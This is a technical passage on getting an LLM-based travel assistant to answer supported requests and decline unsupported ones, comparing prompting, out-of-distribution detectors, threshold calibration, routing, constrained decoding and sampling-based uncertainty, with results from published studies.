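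They conclude that definitions can't replace examples in teaching syntax. This seems right for a private workflow language, which GPT-4 could hardly have seen. Examples should matter less for the travel assistant, whose calls follow a common pattern, and for current models that write code far better than GPT-4 did in 2024. They also say that definitions matched to the request greatly improved results on the held-out functions, but their comparison with Codex changed both the model and the examples, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the definitions.

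In the more recent *In-Context Learning for Diagram Code Generation*, Logacheva, Hellas and colleagues (2026) had models write code for diagrams that explain a text. They chose examples by how a text is organised instead of what it is about, so a text that describes a sequence of steps, for instance, would get an example built around a sequence. One prompt paired an ordinary text with its diagram. Another paired an analysis of a text's structure with the diagram, a combination unlikely to appear in the models' training data. A third prompt had no example.

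People judged 25 diagrams for each combination of prompt and model. With GPT-4o, the share of diagrams that added or omitted content fell from 68% without an example to 52% with the ordinary example and 48% with the unusual one. With o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from 2025, it fell from 60% to 36% and 28%. But the share of good diagrams from GPT-4o fell from 64% without an example to 40% with the unusual example, while o3's rose from 76% to 80%. An example can keep a model closer to its source and still make the output worse if the model handles the example's format badly. With 25 diagrams per group, each diagram changes a share by four points, so the small differences mean little.

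Logacheva and colleagues also tested newer models, including three from the GPT-5.6 family, and had another model score the diagrams for faithfulness to the source. The unusual format raised the predicted score by only 3% to 4%. The researchers did not compare examples chosen by structure with examples chosen by topic or at random, so the study is stronger evidence for using an example than for their way of choosing one. The study also included no requests that the system should have declined.

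A sensible fallback is a small fixed set of examples that covers every function and includes some that show the assistant declining. The search adds examples to this set only when it finds ones close enough to the request.

```
(instruction and function descriptions)
(always: one example per function and two declined requests)
(if close enough: up to four stored requests, answered or declined)
```

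If a traveller asks whether a dog can fly in the cabin, and the store has no examples about animals, the prompt contains the fixed set and the descriptions instead of four irrelevant bookings. "Can I go a day later?" may also have no close match, so a lack of similar examples shouldn't trigger a decline by itself. The builder can choose the cutoff for "close enough" on the development set by comparing results with and without the added examples.

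### Stronger instructions

A builder can also strengthen the instruction to decline. Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues measured the effect of adding a warning that wrong answers have bad consequences in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024). In half of their multiple-choice questions, they replaced the right answer with a wrong one, which left "I don't know / none of the above" as the only correct option. These questions resemble an intent list without a suitable label, though a model could also choose that option because it didn't know the subject.

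The table shows results for 1,000 MMLU exam questions, with no examples in the prompt. "Before" means the prompt offered the option to decline but did not encourage its use. The false-decline rates follow from the published overall abstention rates.

| Model | Correct declines, before | After | False declines, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 26.0% | 38.6% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4 32K | 16.8% | 26.4% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
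| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.4% | 9.2% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 18.6% | 40.0% | 5.2% | 9.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.4% | 46.2% | 4.4% | 16.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.6% | 71.4% | 9.2% | 57.0% |

The number of false declines the clause adds depends heavily on the model. If these rates carried over to 1,000 requests to an assistant, of which 150 were unsupported, the clause would give GPT-4 Turbo about 19 more correct declines and 7 more false ones. It would give Mistral 7B about 79 more correct declines and over 400 more false ones. Mistral 7B's average of correct-answer and correct-decline rates still rises from 33% to 49%, because half of the test questions were unanswerable. A builder who tuned a prompt on such a balanced set could easily choose one that most travellers would find useless.

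Asking for step-by-step reasoning as well raised GPT-4 Turbo's correct declines to 59%, with false declines at 8%. On questions about Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition that models probably have little training data on, the same combination produced 85% correct declines but about 53% false ones. The assistant could have a similar problem with a new fare or an unfamiliar airport, declining requests the system can handle because the model lacks information about the fare or airport.

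Examples can partly undo the clause's effect. With five examples, the same warning and no step-by-step reasoning, Mistral 7B's false declines on MMLU fell from 57% to about 17%, but its correct declines also fell, from 71% to 47%. GPT-4 Turbo's results changed little. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that examples suit larger models and may harm small ones. For most assistants, though, Mistral 7B's large drop in false declines would be worth the loss of correct ones.

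Instructions can also tell the model what to base its answer on. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, presented a passage as a statement by a narrator named Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion", so that the model would rely on the passage instead of its memory. The table shows accuracy on 113 questions about the news. For 50 of them, the passage didn't contain the answer, so the correct response was "I don't know". The reworded prompt in the table used the Bob framing and a short extra instruction.

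| Prompt | GPT-3.5, answerable | GPT-3.5, unanswerable | Llama-2 7B, answerable | Llama-2 7B, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 30.6% | 88.7% | 14.3% |
| Reworded | 100% | 87.8% | 88.7% | 36.7% |
| Plain, three examples | 100% | 73.5% | 56.5% | 69.4% |
| Reworded, three examples | 100% | 89.8% | 43.5% | 91.8% |

GPT-3.5 lost no accuracy on answerable questions, although a perfect score on about 60 questions is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 5%. The new wording alone did not reduce Llama-2's accuracy, but the examples lowered it by 32 points. Both models are obsolete. *Know Or Not* (2025) includes a later version of the prompt that also requires the model to cite the numbered fact it used or write "no citation". The travel assistant's prompt could similarly require the model to quote the function description that covers the request before writing a call, but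 none of the studies above tested this on that kind of task.

The October 2026 experiments with *MisleadQA* show that the option to decline still lowers newer small models' accuracy on questions they could answer. The new instruction was to answer only from applicable context and abstain if it was missing or contradictory. When the only context was a true statement about the wrong year, place or person, abstention rose from 12% to 78%. When the models had the correct statement, their accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3%. Counting only the wrong answers that the instruction prevented would miss this loss. The models had between 8 and 32 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so larger models or models that reason first may lose less accuracy.

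Experiments suggest that an instruction alone has fairly little effect on function calls. Liu and colleagues reduced wrong calls by 11 points with an extra instruction, and Yin and colleagues' line forbidding unlisted tools barely affected their worst model. A useful instruction for the assistant would therefore target the error that the builder sees. If the model makes calls because the details fit, the prompt can address both that and the false declines that a stricter rule might cause.

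```
Turn the request into one function call.
Use a function only if its description covers what the traveller wants done.
A matching city, date or fee is not enough.
Unusual wording is not a reason to decline.
If a detail is missing, use ask(). If no function covers the request, use decline().
```

"Cancel my flight to Rome on 9 June" tests the third line, and "Can I go a day later?" tests the fourth. If the new instruction corrects the model's response to the cancellation request but the model now declines the date change, the builder can remove the stricter lines one at a time to find the cause.

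## Detecting an unfamiliar request before the model answers

A detector gives each request a score and flags it if the score crosses a threshold, before the application uses the model's answer. An assistant that picks its in-context examples by similarity already computes most of what a detector needs, because its search measures how close the request is to every stored example. The builder can log the score, plot it and set a limit on it, which is harder to do with an instruction in a prompt. However, the builder wants to know whether the assistant can serve the request, and the score only measures how unusual the request is.

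### From a request to a decision

An embedding model, or the language model itself, first turns the request into a vector $z$. The detector then compares $z$ with the vectors of the stored examples, $z_1, \ldots, z_n$. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The nearest-neighbour score is the similarity to the closest example:

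$$s(z) = \max_i \cos(z, z_i)$$

If the score is at or above the threshold, the application sends the request to the usual prompt. Otherwise, it might decline, ask a question or call a stronger model. The table shows invented scores for the travel assistant, with the threshold at 0.60.

| Request | Nearest example | Score | Detector | Right output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Get me to Milan on 12 June" | "Get me to Oslo on 2 July" | 0.92 | passes | a call |
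| "Refund my cancelled flight" | "Change my flight to 5 May" | 0.78 | passes | a decline |
| "Can I go a day later?" | "Move my booking to 10 May" | 0.52 | flags | a call |
| "Show my last bank statement" | "Pay the baggage fee" | 0.31 | flags | a decline |

The detector misclassifies both the refund and the date change. No threshold would correct both errors, because the refund scores higher than the date change.

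### Distance in standard deviations

Cosine similarity gives every direction in the vector space the same weight. If the stored requests vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another, a difference in the second direction ought to count for more. Mahalanobis distance allows for this by using the mean of the example vectors, $\mu$, and their covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which records how much they vary in each direction:

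$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)}$$

Take vectors of only two numbers that vary independently, with a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance. Their Mahalanobis distances are $\sqrt{2^2/4} = 1$ and $\sqrt{2^2/0.25} = 4$, because the first point is one standard deviation from the mean and the second is four. (Many papers leave out the square root, which gives 1 and 16 but ranks requests in the same order.)

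If an assistant has several functions, the detector needs a mean for each one and uses the distance to the nearest mean. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes this version, with a single covariance matrix for all classes.

Real vectors are much longer, often 768 numbers or more, and six points can vary around their mean in at most five directions. With 768 numbers, the estimated variance is zero in the other 763 directions, so the matrix has no inverse and the formula in effect divides by zero. Giving each function its own matrix makes this worse, because each function's two examples vary only along a line. A shared matrix pools the variation around the three means, but six examples still cover only three directions.

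A large enough pool of examples can make the covariance matrix invertible. With 100 functions and ten stored requests for each, a separate matrix for each function would cover only nine directions, but one shared across all functions could cover up to 900. That is enough for vectors of 768 numbers, though the estimate would be noisy. Adding a small constant to every variance also makes the matrix invertible, but the constant then largely determines the score in directions where the examples don't vary. With only a handful of examples, the nearest-neighbour score is safer because it needs no covariance matrix. It also avoids Mahalanobis distance's assumption that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud around its mean, which Lang and colleagues call a strong distributional assumption.

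Liu, Zhan and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied surface fit) show the difference clearly in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023). They treated half of the travel intents in CLINC150 as supported and half as unsupported, so the unsupported requests were near ones. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023, on some or all of the supported examples and built the detectors from equally small sets. The table shows AUROC and the share of unsupported requests that got through when the detector accepted 95% of supported ones.

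| Examples per intent | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, cosine | Let through, Mahalanobis | Let through, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.910 | 100% | 48.1% |
| 5 | 0.897 | 0.974 | 64.4% | 14.8% |
| 10 | 0.975 | 0.982 | 13.7% | 7.8% |
| All | 0.980 | 0.978 | 4.5% | 4.9% |

With one example per intent, each example is its own mean, so there is no variation to estimate and Mahalanobis distance does no better than chance. It worked with five or ten examples per intent, even though LLaMA-7B's vectors have 4,096 numbers, far more than there were examples, so the software presumably used a workaround. The model was also fine-tuned on more examples each time, so some of the improvement comes from fine-tuning rather than the detector. Cosine similarity did well with little data, but even with an AUROC of 0.91, almost half of the unsupported requests got through.

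### Unfamiliar wording and unsupported actions

A better measure of distance doesn't prevent the travel assistant's two errors. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) describes a simple case of the same problem. Each input has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both usually close to zero. Apart from some noise, the correct label depends only on whether $x_1$ is positive. The input (1, 1000) lies many standard deviations from any training data, yet a classifier that ignores $x_2$ can still label it correctly. The paper leaves open whether a detector should flag this input.

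The request "Can I go a day later?" resembles that input. If $x_1$ measured the action the traveller wants and $x_2$ measured how casually they ask for it, the date change would be normal in $x_1$ and extreme in $x_2$. The refund would be normal in tone and topic, and wrong only in the action. A distance score adds up all the differences, so a large irrelevant difference can outweigh a small one that determines whether the request is supported. The score can therefore show that a request is unfamiliar, but an unfamiliar request may still be supported.

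A builder who knew which directions mattered could ignore the rest. Li and colleagues tested this on four image classifiers by restricting Mahalanobis distance to the directions that best exposed a given set of unfamiliar images. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, but finding those directions required access to the unfamiliar images. Directions that worked well for one set made detection worse on others. For the travel assistant, this suggests that a detector tuned on refund requests could get worse at spotting hotel requests.

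In another experiment, a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the classifier's training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats. Language models' pretraining text covers refunds and date changes, so their vectors probably separate those two better than that. Irrelevant directions are still a problem, since the vectors also encode tone, length and topic.

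In *ELOQ*, Peng and colleagues ranked 2,000 news articles by their similarity to each unanswerable question. The article the question was based on ranked first about half the time, and it was among the top ten for 75% to 85% of questions, depending on the search method. A detector that accepted any question with a close match would let most of these questions through, although none of the articles contained the answers.

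### What the vector represents

Much of the research has tried to improve the vectors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022), by Ren and colleagues, studies models that summarise or translate. Their method averages the vectors of all the tokens in a text and measures the Mahalanobis distance of that average from the training texts. To decide which outputs to keep, they combined this distance with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. They used encoder-decoder models, an older design than that of today's chat models, but expected the method to work with other designs.

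Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, show how averaging token vectors can lose information a detector needs. In their example, a normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while an unusual text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both texts average to about (0, 0), so a detector that measures the distance between averages cannot tell them apart. In a 30-word message about a flight to Lisbon, the word "refund" would contribute only a thirtieth of the average, although it would also somewhat affect the other words' vectors.

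AP-OOD replaces the single average with several weighted ones. Each has a learned vector $w$ and gives more weight to the tokens that match it. If the columns of $Z$ are the token vectors, the weighted average is

$$\bar{z} = Z\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta Z^\top w)$$

where softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A larger $\beta$ concentrates the weight on the best matches, and $\beta = 0$ gives the ordinary average. AP-OOD pools the tokens of the whole training set in the same way, measures the gap between the two results along $w$, and adds up the squared gaps for all the learned vectors. The language model's own weights don't change.

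The main test used a model that had learned to summarise BBC articles. The table shows the share of texts from other sources that the detector accepted when it accepted 95% of BBC articles. Deep SVDD, the best earlier method on average, learns to map normal texts close to a single point.

| Source of the texts | Mahalanobis | Deep SVDD | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 92.2% | 74.2% | 12.9% |
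| 38 news publications | 64.0% | 36.1% | 5.8% |
| Reddit posts | 2.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Casual dialogues | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Average | 39.7% | 27.8% | 4.7% |

The gain was much smaller in translation, where AP-OOD missed 70.4% of unusual texts, compared with 77.1% for the best alternative. It also learned from 100,000 normal texts in both tasks, so it is no use to an assistant that has only six examples. Hofmann and colleagues tested it on one small decoder-only model but left large language models to future work.

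The CNN result is the most impressive in the table but the hardest to apply to an assistant. Flagging CNN articles made sense for the older summariser, because Ren and colleagues had found that such a model often summarised them as "All images are copyrighted". A current chat model can summarise them well. Much of this test concerns what Lang and colleagues call a non-semantic shift, which a capable assistant should handle. A detector that is better at identifying a change of publisher may also be more likely to flag travellers who write in an unusual way.

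Detection also depends on the model that supplies the vectors. Liu and colleagues tested LLaMA models without fine-tuning, using the vector of the last token. On far requests, the cosine detector had an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size. On the near travel requests, it accepted 74% with the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% with the 65-billion-parameter model, while accepting 95% of supported requests. These detectors compared requests with the full validation set, so a builder with only a few examples should expect worse results.

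Vectors from RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, nearly all point the same way. The average cosine similarity between two travel requests was 0.999 for RoBERTa, compared with 0.53 for LLaMA-7B. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore accept almost every request with RoBERTa and might reject many supported requests with LLaMA-7B. Compressing the same model can also change the scores. Storing LLaMA-7B's weights as 8-bit numbers lowered the cosine detector's AUROC from 0.990 to 0.960 on a test with far out-of-distribution requests, so the builder should set the threshold again after any change of model.

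### Comparing the request with what the assistant offers

Some detectors use more than similarity to past requests. Peng and colleagues trained one to judge whether a document could answer a question. They gave a language model an instruction, the question and the document, followed by a reserved token that has no meaning because it never appeared in the model's training data. The final hidden state at that token summarises the whole input. They kept the language model frozen and trained a small two-layer network to classify the question as answerable or not from that hidden state.

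They built such classifiers for Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On the 216 questions that people had checked, each classifier was more accurate than the same model answering a direct question about the document. The Llama 3.2 3B classifier roughly matched direct answers from Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini. A baseline that encoded the question and the document separately did worse than all of these, which suggests the model has to process the two together.

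The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers. They learned from about 15,000 labelled questions made by the same procedure as the test questions, while the direct prompt had no examples. The prompt also asked whether the question mentioned people, places or other entities missing from the document, which is narrower than asking whether the document answers it. Even so, the design suits the problem, because the classifier learns from unsupported questions and doesn't have to treat every strange question as unsupported. For the travel assistant, the function descriptions would replace the document, but none of these studies tested that. The classifiers also require access to the model's hidden states.

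Arora and colleagues made a simpler change to the distance score. Their language models got worse at declining as the list of intents grew, so they moved that decision to a separate step. In the first step, the prompt offers only supported labels and the model must choose one. In the second, the system calculates the average cosine similarity between the hidden state for the request and those for the stored examples of the chosen label, and declines if it is too low. For the refund, the model would probably choose `change_flight`, and the system would compare the request only with the two date changes. The table compares this method with an ordinary prompt for Mistral 7B on the three *HINT3* chatbots.

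| | Unsupported-request recall, prompt | Two steps | Accuracy on supported requests, prompt | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattresses | 0.465 | 0.715 | 0.842 | 0.767 |
| Supplements | 0.376 | 0.782 | 0.863 | 0.736 |
| Gaming | 0.205 | 0.950 | 0.689 | 0.411 |

The second step added about 300 milliseconds on a single graphics card. Overall accuracy rose on all three chatbots, most on the gaming one, where it went from 0.357 to 0.780. But about 68% of the gaming test requests were unsupported, so a system that declined nearly everything would score well. If only 15% were unsupported, the same rates would give an accuracy of 0.62 for the prompt and 0.49 for the two-step method. The method improves overall accuracy only when unsupported requests make up more than 23% to 27% of traffic, depending on the chatbot. Arora and colleagues point out that a lower threshold would reduce the loss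 on supported requests, but it would also reduce recall.

### Setting the threshold

The simplest way to set a threshold uses only supported requests that are not in the example store. With 200 of them, the builder sorts their scores and puts the threshold just above the tenth lowest, so that the detector flags 5% of them. The stored examples can't be used for this, because each one's nearest neighbour is itself, with a similarity of 1.

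*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to a small intent classifier, using the top label's probability as the score. Accepting a share $1 - \alpha$ of supported requests requires setting the threshold at the $\alpha$-quantile of their scores. (The paper prints $1 - \alpha$, which would reject most of them.) The paper also describes choosing the threshold that gives the best accuracy on supported validation requests. Raising the threshold can't improve accuracy on these requests, because none of them should be declined, so this method would choose a threshold above zero only if it broke ties in favour of a higher value.

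A rule based only on supported requests sets the false-decline rate but doesn't control recall, the share of unsupported requests it catches. To balance the two errors, the builder needs unsupported requests in the development set, an estimate of their share of traffic, and a judgment of how serious each error is. The invented figures below are for 1,000 requests, 150 of them unsupported. The penalty is 1 for a false decline and 1, 3 or 5 for answering an unsupported request.

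| Threshold | Unsupported requests answered | False declines | Total cost at 1 | At 3 | At 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 90 | 17 | **107** | 287 | 467 |
| 0.70 | 60 | 51 | 111 | **231** | 351 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 170 | 200 | 260 | **320** |

The best threshold depends on how heavily each error is penalized, just as a larger penalty for wrong answers raises the confidence needed to justify a guess. The count of unsupported requests answered should exclude any that the detector lets through but the prompted model then declines. The severity of errors also differs between functions, so requests that lead to `pay_fee` could have a stricter threshold than those that lead to `change_flight`, if the development set has enough of each.

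### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration is a small refinement of the percentile rule that comes with a guarantee. Let the strangeness of a request be $1 - s$, so that unfamiliar requests score high. The builder collects $n$ supported requests, picks the highest acceptable false-decline rate $\alpha$, and sets the limit at the $k$-th smallest strangeness, where

$$k = \lceil (n + 1)(1 - \alpha) \rceil$$

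and the brackets mean rounding up. The detector flags a new request if it is stranger than the limit. With 99 calibration requests and $\alpha = 5\%$, $k$ is 95.

This works because a new supported request from the same source as the other 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the strangeness ranking. The detector flags it only in the last five, so the probability of a false flag is at most 5%. The argument doesn't depend on the distribution of the scores or the quality of the vectors, but it needs at least 19 requests. With fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$, and the only way to guarantee 5% is to accept every request.

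The guarantee does not cover unsupported requests. A detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy it and catch only 5% of refund requests. The guaranteed 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With one particular set of 99 requests, the true rate could easily be from about 2% to 10%, and a larger set narrows this range. The 5% is an average over travellers too, so the detector could flag 3% of requests from fluent writers and 20% from people writing in a second language. Calibrating separately for each group fixes this if the builder can identify the groups.

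The ranking argument fails when new requests don't come from the same source as the calibration requests. Colleagues who write test requests tend to use full sentences, unlike travellers typing on their phones. A strike or a new fare changes what people ask and how they phrase it. Logs can also be misleading if they contain only requests that an earlier detector accepted, because the strangest supported requests will be missing. A builder who tries many embedding models and keeps the one with the best calibration result needs fresh requests to calibrate it.

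False declines matter less if the system responds to a flagged request with a question instead of a refusal. Rashwan and colleagues mention CICC, a method that turns a classifier's uncertainty into clarification questions, with similar guarantees. The system keeps a set of possible intents that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, and asks the user to choose if the set has more than one. That would help with "Sort out my flight", but the guarantee again applies only to supported requests.

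### Routing between a small classifier and a language model

A builder can also use a flag to choose which model handles a request. A small classifier, which is cheap and fast, can handle the familiar requests, so the builder pays for the language model only on the rest. In tests by Arora and colleagues, one such classifier took about 0.03 seconds per request, compared with 1.7 seconds for Claude 3 Haiku.

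Arora and colleagues ran the small classifier several times on each request, switching off a random tenth of its connections each time (Monte Carlo dropout). They passed the request to the language model when the runs disagreed, a sign of uncertainty. With ten runs, the combined system had an average F1 score of 0.696, compared with 0.658 for the classifier alone and 0.736 for Claude 3 Haiku alone, and took 43% as long as Haiku. On OADP, the set of forum questions about unfamiliar kinds of product, it scored only 0.489 against Haiku's 0.619. The classifier alone had caught none of the unsupported requests there. It had probably made the same mistake on most runs, so many requests that needed the language model never reached it.

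*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) measures uncertainty with a distance-like score instead. The method rebuilds each request's vector from a set of typical vectors and treats the request as unfamiliar if the error is large. Unfamiliar requests go to Llama 3.1 8B, which receives descriptions of the classifier's three most likely intents and either chooses one or declines. The table gives F1 scores for different amounts of routing, with and without fine-tuning the language model. The company data contains 6,492 real messages to a deployed system.

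| Requests sent to the language model | *HINT3*, off the shelf | *HINT3*, fine-tuned | Company data, off the shelf | Company data, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.607 | 0.722 | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| Some | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.826 | 0.857 |
| Many | 0.628 | 0.761 | 0.790 | 0.853 |
| All | 0.623 | 0.757 | 0.748 | 0.850 |

On the company data, results got steadily worse as more requests went to the off-the-shelf model, because it was replacing a classifier that had plenty of training data and was usually right. Even with a fine-tuned model, sending every request was slightly worse than sending many. On the gaming chatbot, the fine-tuned system with heavy routing had a recall of 0.748 and an accuracy of 0.557 on supported requests, compared with 0.950 and 0.411 for the two-step method. Zaera and colleagues reasonably consider the fine-tuned system's balance more usable, although that system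 still mishandles over 40% of supported requests.

The router also sets an upper limit on recall. At the strictest setting, it sent only 70% of the supplement chatbot's unsupported requests to the language model. The other 30% went to the classifier, which can't decline a request, so they received wrong labels. At the loosest setting, the router sent 96% to the language model. A builder should therefore measure the router's recall separately from the language model's.

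The travel assistant is too small to need a separate classifier, but it can use the same idea. A flagged request would go to the separate yes-or-no question about the functions, so "Can I go a day later?" would lead to an extra model call instead of a false decline. The refund request would still pass the detector. If the store also holds declined requests, the detector might catch the refund request by flagging any message that is closer to a declined request than to any answered example. This works only for the kinds of unsupported request that the builder has already collected, so a traveller who asks to put a flight in someone else's name may still get a date change.

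## Checking the output and choosing the reply

Once the model has written a call, the application can inspect it before running it. Unlike a detector, which uses only the request, an output check can compare the request with a specific call. Some checks take milliseconds, and others need hundreds of extra generations. All of them can miss a call that has the right form but does something the traveller didn't ask for.

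### Validation against the real functions

The easiest check is to compare the call with the list of functions. The function name must be on the list, the arguments must be the ones that function takes, and each value must have an allowed form, such as a real date. The application can also compare the call with the current booking, which is for Lisbon on 3 May. The examples below show which of four wrong outputs for "Refund my cancelled flight" these checks would catch.

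| Output | Result |
|---|---|
| `refund_flight(city="Lisbon")` | fails: no such function |
| `pay_fee(type="refund")` | fails if `type` allows only "baggage" and "seat" |
| `change_flight(date="3 May")` | fails only the booking check: the flight is already on 3 May |
| `change_flight(date="10 May")` | passes |

The last call contains a date that the traveller never mentioned. It is better to ask the traveller to confirm such a value than to decline the request. A rule that every value must appear in the request or the booking would block this call, but it would also block the correct answer to "Can I go a day later?", because "4 May" appears in neither.

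When a check fails, many applications send the error message back to the model and let it try again. This makes sense for a misspelt argument. After `refund_flight`, though, the model may try `change_flight`, and that call could pass the check. It's safer to ask the separate yes-or-no question of whether any function covers the request. That also gives the assistant a chance to recover if the model wrote `move_flight` for an ordinary date change.

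### Constrained decoding and its trap

Constrained decoding enforces the format while the model writes. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid call and sets the probability of all others to zero. The model chooses among the remaining tokens, so it can't produce an invalid name.

This can make the output worse if the grammar (the set of rules for a valid output) doesn't let the model decline. Suppose each function name starts with a different token, and the second column shows the probability the model assigns to each name. These probabilities are invented.

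| Name | No constraint | Three functions only | Three functions and `decline` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refund_flight` | 60% | – | – |
| `decline` | 20% | – | 50% |
| `change_flight` | 15% | 75% | 37.5% |
| `pay_fee` | 5% | 25% | 12.5% |

Without a grammar constraint, the most likely output is an invented function, which validation would catch. If the grammar allows only the three real functions, every output is a wrong call that passes validation. Adding `decline` to the grammar only halves the errors in this example.

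Even a grammar that includes a "none" option can hurt performance. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), the grammar listed all the valid tool names plus special outputs such as "None". It raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at choosing a tool from 49.5% to 78.1% on one benchmark by removing format errors. But Qwen2.5-3B's score on the reliability part of MetaTool, a benchmark that includes cases where no tool fits, fell from 83.6% to 60.9%. The paper suggests this is likely because a list of tool names biases the model towards writing one of them.

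The gain in correctness also depends on how often the model makes format errors without constrained decoding. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested constrained decoding on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. The constraint changed accuracy by 0.0 percentage points for the Llama and Mistral models, whose calls were already always in a valid format. In examples from *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), the constraint corrected invented function names but allowed calls with wrong argument values, because the values had the right type.

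Constrained decoding can add very little computation. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), five small models matched the required format in 79% to 93% of cases without constraints and in 100% with them. XGrammar, one of the two programs tested, took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare each format and typically slowed generation by 2% to 4%. The other, Outlines, took 2 to 5 seconds on average to prepare each format and slowed most of the models by 9% to 13%.

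A grammar can also keep the model from reasoning before it answers. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a small model may need to write out intermediate steps, and that a rigid format can produce a wrong answer in a valid form. A builder can let the model reason freely first and apply the grammar only to the call. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a grammar determines where the output stops as well as which tokens it may contain. Its experiments therefore include an unconstrained model whose output is cut off after one line, which separates the effect of the grammar from that of a shorter answer.

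Systems that require every reply to be in JSON can have the opposite problem. Some models mark a function call with special tags, and *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains that an active JSON grammar can make those tags impossible to write. The assistant would then never call a function, and a builder who looked only at unsupported requests might think it was correctly choosing not to.

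### Sampling the answer several times

A model that is unsure what to write will often write different things when it answers the same request repeatedly. Semantic entropy measures this disagreement. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, credit the method to Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar and use it as a baseline. It groups the sampled answers by meaning and calculates

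$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of samples in group $k$. The result is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more groups. The samples below are invented.

| Request | Ten samples, grouped by meaning | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I go a day later?" | 10 move the flight to 4 May | 0 |
| "Refund my cancelled flight" | 4 change the date, 3 decline, 2 call `refund_flight`, 1 calls `pay_fee` | 1.28 |
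| "Cancel my flight to Rome on 9 June" | 10 book a flight to Rome on 9 June | 0 |

For the refund, the entropy is $-(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 1.28$. This counts the three declines as one answer and the two `refund_flight` calls as another, though the declines might use different words and the calls different arguments. Counting each separately would raise the entropy to 1.75, making harmless differences in wording look like uncertainty. Function calls are easy to group once the application has put dates and names into a standard form. Grouping free-text replies requires another model to judge whether two replies mean the same thing.

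A threshold of 0.5 would stop the refund and let the date change through. It would also let through the cancellation, where the model books a second flight all ten times. Entropy measures how consistent the model's samples are, and a model can be consistently wrong. The evidence on surface fit suggests that this will happen with detailed requests, since a city and a date make the model more likely to choose `book_flight` in every sample.

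Agreement is weaker evidence when there are few samples. If a model writes the same wrong booking call 90% of the time, ten samples will all contain it in 35% of cases, and three samples will in 73%. Ten samples require about ten times as much generation as one, though the application can request them in parallel and some providers charge less for repeated prompts. The builder also has to leave some randomness in the sampling, because without it the answers to any request will be nearly identical.

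### The posterior hallucination rate

Semantic entropy works for any question and makes no special use of the examples in the prompt. *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure designed for in-context learning. It assumes that a hidden rule $f$, called a mechanism, generated the examples. This mechanism is much the same as the "concept" in the Bayesian theory of in-context learning.

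For a request $x$, let $A(f, x)$ be a set that contains the response with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ if $f$ is the rule. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, it covers at least 95% of what the rule would produce. A response outside the set counts as a hallucination. If $f^\star$ is the true rule and $D_n$ the $n$ examples in the prompt, the true hallucination rate is the probability that the model's response falls outside $A(f^\star, x)$. Nobody can observe $f^\star$, so the posterior hallucination rate averages over all the rules that the examples leave open:

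$$h_\epsilon(x) = \iint \mathbb{1}\{y \notin A(f, x)\}\; dP(y \mid x, D_n)\; dP(f \mid D_n)$$

The indicator is 1 when response $y$ is a hallucination under rule $f$ and 0 otherwise.

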